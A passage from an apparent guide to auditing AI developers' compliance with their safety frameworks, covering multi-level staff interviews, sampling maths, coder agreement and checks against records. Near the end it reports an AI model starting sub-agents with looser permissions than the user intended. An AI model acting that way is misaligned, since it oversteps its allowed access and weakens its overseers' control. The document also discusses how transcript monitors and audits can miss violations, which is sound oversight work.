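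Job titles are a poor guide to influence where hierarchies are flat. An engineer who can switch on access for the whole company has more influence over a claim about access than most managers do. The auditor should therefore assign people to levels separately for each claim, by what they do in relation to that claim, so the same researcher might count as a decision-maker for one claim and as frontline staff for another.

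Auditors need to date both the rule and the map of who is responsible for it, because either can change. In August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattack skills. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). During a change like that, executives and engineers could easily name different people as responsible for the same test.

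Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a new model could replace the one being audited before a four-month audit ends. It is safer to audit decisions from the past year against the version of the rule that applied when each was made.

### 3. Draw the sample

The auditor interviews all 8 executives, 2 directors who oversee safety, 10 managers and 40 frontline staff. She picks the managers and staff at random from full lists, for the confidentiality and fairness reasons described earlier.

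A random sample this size can easily miss a secret. Suppose that 8 of the 400 frontline staff know that somebody stopped one model's tests halfway and recorded them as complete. The chance that a random sample of 40 includes at least one of them is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{392}{40}}{\binom{400}{40}} \approx 0.57$$

The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain none of the eight. If each of the eight has a 50% chance of mentioning the problem if interviewed, each has about a 5% chance of being in the sample and mentioning it. The auditor's chance of hearing about the problem falls to roughly $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to interview 124 people if everyone spoke freely, and about 250 if only half did.

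She can do much better by using her map. The testing team, the tools team and the first users of new models might total 50 people, including six of the eight. She could draw 25 of her 40 names from that group and 15 from the other 350 staff.

| How she draws 40 people | Chance if all would speak | Chance if half would speak |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 400 | 57% | 34% |
| 25 from the group of 50, which includes six of the eight | 99% | 84% |
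| 25 from the group of 50, which includes none of the eight | 30% | 16% |

If her map is wrong, the targeted sample does worse than a random one, as the last row shows. Keeping 15 names for everyone else partly protects her against this.

A targeted sample also distorts averages unless the auditor weights the answers by group size. Suppose she interviews 25 of the 50 people in the targeted group and 15 of the other 350 frontline staff. If 15 people in the first set and 2 in the second describe early use of a model, that is 17 of 40, or 43%. But 60% of the targeted group is 30 people, and 13% of the other 350 is about 47, so the best estimate for the whole frontline is 77 of 400, or 19%. Even this is rough, because most of it depends on the answers of the 15 people interviewed outside the targeted group.

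### 4. Ask matched questions

Everyone hears the same core questions in the same words:

- Think of the last new model that staff started using. What had to happen before they could use it?
- When did someone outside the testing team first use it, and when did its tests finish?
- If the tests ran late and a team needed the model, what would happen?
- If staff used 1,000 models like this one before the tests finished, how many would cause serious harm?

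The interviewer lets people tell the story before asking for dates or numbers, and nobody sees the written rule until the end. Each person then gets questions that fit their role:

| Person | Further questions |
|---|---|
| Director | How would you find out that staff had used a model too early? When did you last hear of a case? |
| Executive | Who can allow an exception? How many did they allow last year, and how do you know? |
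| Manager | When did your team last want a model before its tests were finished? What did you do, and whom did you tell? |
| Engineer | Can you show me how you opened the last new model? What did you know about its tests at the time? |

Finally, the interviewer shows everyone the rule and asks what it means. An engineer who thinks "model" covers only products for sale may have broken the rule while believing he was following it.

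### 5. Trace real decisions

People asked about a policy in general tend to give general answers, so the auditor also follows five models from the end of training to their first use by staff. She should choose them from the system that stores the company's models, because the testing team's list would omit any model that nobody had sent for testing.

In a financial walkthrough, auditors following the PCAOB's *AS 2201* ask staff at each important point what they think the company's procedures require. The answers can reveal controls that are missing or ignored.

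For the latest model at the invented developer, the auditor might reconstruct these events:

- **3 June:** The model appears in the internal tools, and the engineer starts using it.
- **12 June:** The tests begin. The engineer hears about them.
- **19 June:** The head of testing signs the results.
- **24 June:** The chief executive tells the board that tests always come first.

The auditor asks each person involved what they knew on each date. The tools engineer who created the default setting says he did so two years ago, when the company's models could do little damage, and nobody has reviewed it since.

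### 6. Code the answers without knowing who gave them

An auditor who expects executives to be out of touch may read a vague answer as ignorance from an executive but as caution from an engineer. To prevent this, someone else removes names, titles and phrases such as "my direct reports" from the 60 transcripts. Two coders then read the transcripts separately and decide whether each one describes a model being used before its tests were complete.

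Removing identifying details may not stop the coders from recognising an executive by the way she talks. The auditor can check by asking them to guess each speaker's level. Since 40 of the 60 speakers are frontline staff, a coder who always guessed "frontline" would be right 67% of the time. If the coders do much better than that, the removal has failed to hide the speakers' levels.

Suppose that they code the transcripts like this:

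| | Coder B: early use | Coder B: no early use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: early use | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Coder A: no early use | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 24 | 36 | 60 |

They agree on 50 of 60, or 83%. But two people who coded at random would agree fairly often too, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. In this case

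$$p_e = \frac{22}{60}\times\frac{24}{60} + \frac{38}{60}\times\frac{36}{60} \approx 0.527$$

so kappa is $(0.833 - 0.527)/(1 - 0.527)$, or about 0.65. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more than chance. A common threshold for a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 0.667 for even tentative conclusions, so 0.65 is a little low. The coders should look at the ten answers on which they disagreed. Perhaps several people said that colleagues "had a look" at a model early, and the definition of use didn't cover that. The auditor can then tighten the definition and have two new coders start again.

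Kappa can be misleadingly low when almost every answer gets the same code. If the coders agreed on 2 cases of early use and 54 cases of none, and each found 2 more cases that the other did not, they would agree 93% of the time but kappa would be only 0.46. Similarly, in *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), coders rating the relevance of students' interview answers gave the same score 93% of the time, but alpha was 0.37 because nearly every answer got top marks.

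Admissions of serious wrongdoing will usually be rare, so the auditor should publish the full table and have both coders reread anything either one flagged. The auditor should investigate a believable account of a faked test whatever the kappa is.

After discussion, the coders agree on 21 cases of early use. Seventeen come from frontline staff, four from managers, and none from executives or directors.

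### 7. Check the answers against records and classify the gaps

Here are five pairs of answers, with what the auditor finds in the records.

| Subject | Higher level | Lower level | Records | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the June model | Chief executive: "After the tests." | Engineer: "The day it appeared." | Access began on 3 June, and the tests finished on 19 June. | Practice |
| Exceptions | Director: "There aren't any." | Manager: "I signed one in the spring." | The policy allows waivers, but no board paper mentions them. | Knowledge |
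| Harm in 1,000 cases of early use | Manager: "One at most." | Security engineer: "Twenty." | Nobody has written down an estimate. | Belief |
| Late tests | Chief executive: "The team waits." | Manager: "The team gets the model." | Tests ran late four times last year, and no team waited. | Priority |
| Who runs the tests | Executive: "Our safety team." | Engineer: "An outside firm." | The safety team hired a firm to run two of the five tests. | Harmless |

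When two people's accounts differ, the auditor first checks whether they are talking about the same model, date and rule. If both accounts can be true and the safeguard still works, the difference is harmless. She then looks for a departure from the rule and asks whether each person knew about it, how dangerous they thought it was, and whether they thought safety or speed should take priority if the two conflicted.

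Some gaps have more than one cause. The chief executive probably doesn't know about the default setting, so the first row also contains a gap of knowledge. By "the team waits", she could mean that she believes this happens or that she wants it to happen. The auditor can ask her when a team last waited. If she is surprised to learn that none did last year, she didn't know what was happening, but if she says those launches were too important to delay, her priorities differ from the policy.

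Under *AS 2201*, the evidence that a control works ordinarily gets stronger as the auditor moves from asking staff to watching them, then to inspecting documents, and finally to repeating the control. If a company claims that ordinary accounts can't open a model until the testing team has finished with it, the auditor could ask an engineer with such an account to try, provided that the company agrees and the engineer stops at the login screen.

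According to the standard, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. For example, forty interviewees saying they waited would not prove that nobody uses models early, since three early logins could still disprove it.

### 8. Let the company reply, then report

The auditor sends her factual findings to the company and the teams concerned before she publishes, as the PCAOB does with the firms it inspects. The invented developer might reply that the engineer's early use was "research", so the rule didn't cover it. Because she agreed on a definition of internal use at the start, she can reject that argument while still printing it. If the company shows that one log recorded times in the wrong time zone, she corrects the date.

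*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that a company could decide before a review what it will delay if the review finds it isn't following its framework. Here, the company could agree not to add another model to its internal tools until the tools team has changed the default setting. That promise is easier to make before the review because nobody knows yet which launch it will delay.

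The public report might conclude: "Of the five models we traced, three were available to staff before the tests were complete. A waiver covered one of these. No executive we interviewed knew about the default setting that gave staff access to the other two." The report should give the version of the policy and the date of the settings, and explain which changes would make the finding out of date. The board should get a fuller version, but without details that could identify interviewees.

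### How does this compare with existing proposals?

*Third-party compliance reviews* distinguishes between interviews with senior executives, with the people who run a process, and with staff who know how it works day to day. Its cheapest option uses only high-level sources, such as board minutes and interviews with executives, so reviewers would get only leadership's account of each gap in the table. Its middle option adds staff interviews.

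*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) sets out an internal audit with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. It illustrates the audit with two invented products, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool for screening reports of child abuse. In the mapping stage, auditors record who was involved and do an ethnographic field study that includes semi-structured interviews with people close to the development work. The interviews come before the tests, so what an engineer says can change what the auditors test.

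Raji and colleagues want this fieldwork partly because decisions that make sense locally can combine to cause a failure, as happened with the default setting. But they audit one AI system at a time and mostly interview the people who build it. A cross-level audit would also interview the directors and executives who rely on those people's work.

Brundage and colleagues give rough costs for their four levels of assurance, which they describe as very uncertain, and list what each level would miss:

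| Level | Time and cost | Interviews | What auditors could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Staff in safety, security, policy and product | Problems in areas they did not sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
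| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | All relevant staff | Collusion between several parties, compromised monitoring or hardware supply |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Staff, at short notice | Completely new ways of evading checks, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

A cross-level audit belongs at the second level, the lowest at which auditors compare practice with policy. It would improve the interviews at that level but leave its other weaknesses. For example, if only three of the 400 frontline staff knew about a secret training run, a random sample of 40 would have about a 27% chance of including at least one of them.

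The interviews need not be very expensive. If each of the 60 takes six hours, including preparation and coding, they would take 360 hours in total. Tracing five models might take another 150 hours, and the mapping, checking and reporting about 190. At $300 an hour, these 700 hours would cost $210,000. That is less than the cost of the first level of assurance, but it excludes any testing of the company's models, and each further claim would add to it.

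### Contractors and AI agents

A staff list leaves out contractors, who may know the most about a particular safeguard. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration had connected the supposedly isolated models to the internet. An auditor who interviewed only Anthropic's employees might not have met anyone who set up the connection. The auditor should ask for the names of contractors who build tests, label data or manage security, and get their employers' permission to interview them.

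AI agents do much of the work at these companies but have no rank. They can also break the rule about new models without anyone deciding to. For instance, an automated coding system might switch to the newest model as soon as it appears. The map should therefore include the people who set each agent's permissions, start its tasks and receive its alerts. The auditor can ask an executive, a manager and an engineer what agents may do without approval, then compare their answers with the actual settings.

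Even permission settings can be misleading if agents delegate work. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes rare cases in which the model started other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended. An engineer could accurately describe the limits he had set without knowing that some agents were running with looser ones.

Anthropic looked for more cases like the four incidents by scanning transcripts for signs of internet access, then using Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents again but no others as severe. An auditor who relied on a similar scan should hide some known violations in the data to see whether the software finds them, and should read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. If she read 300 of these and found nothing, up to about 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain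 a violation, which would be 100,000 in a collection of ten million.

### Can AI conduct the interviews?

Software could interview all 400 frontline staff in the time a person needs to interview 40, and it could ask everyone the core questions in exactly the same words. The best direct evidence on quality comes from Guven and colleagues, who randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either an AI or a trained but non-expert person. Both kinds of interview took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from each student. There was no clear difference in how specific the answers were, although the study was too small to rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

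The AI malfunctioned on the first day, repeating questions and once producing long irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day. The only students who skipped questions were those the AI interviewed. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the interviewing system, does not present it as a replacement for expert interviewers.

The study used a model with only 7 billion parameters, so current models would probably ask better follow-up questions. But the students were talking about asking for help with their studies, which is much less risky than telling an auditor that your boss ignores a safety rule. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) points out that trust and power shape interviews. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) lists more practical risks, such as shallow follow-up questions, misunderstood answers and summaries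 that omit important details. Auditors should therefore code full transcripts instead of AI summaries.

Using an AI to interview everyone could make up for people being much less frank with it than with a human. If a human auditor interviews a random sample of 40 people, each of the eight who know about the faked test has a 10% chance of being selected. If half of them would tell a human interviewer, the auditor has a 34% chance of hearing about it. An AI that interviewed all 400 people would have the same chance if each of the eight had a 5% chance of telling it. If each had a 25% chance of telling it, the AI would have a 90% chance of hearing about the test. These figures assume that all eight agree to be interviewed, but people with something to hide may be the most likely to refuse.

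Staff might reasonably worry if their employer's own model interviewed them, because the company could have access to the transcripts. Guven and colleagues ran an open-weight model on their own computers partly to keep control of the data, and an auditor could do the same. She could also test her questions on simulated staff before interviewing real staff. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) tested five AI interviewers on simulated participants and 450 real ones.

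For now, a person should interview the directors, the executives and anyone whose answers conflict with the records, since those conversations depend most on good follow-up questions. The AI can interview everyone else. To find out whether staff are less frank with the AI, the auditor could randomly assign some of them to a human interviewer and compare how many in each group report using a model before its tests were complete.
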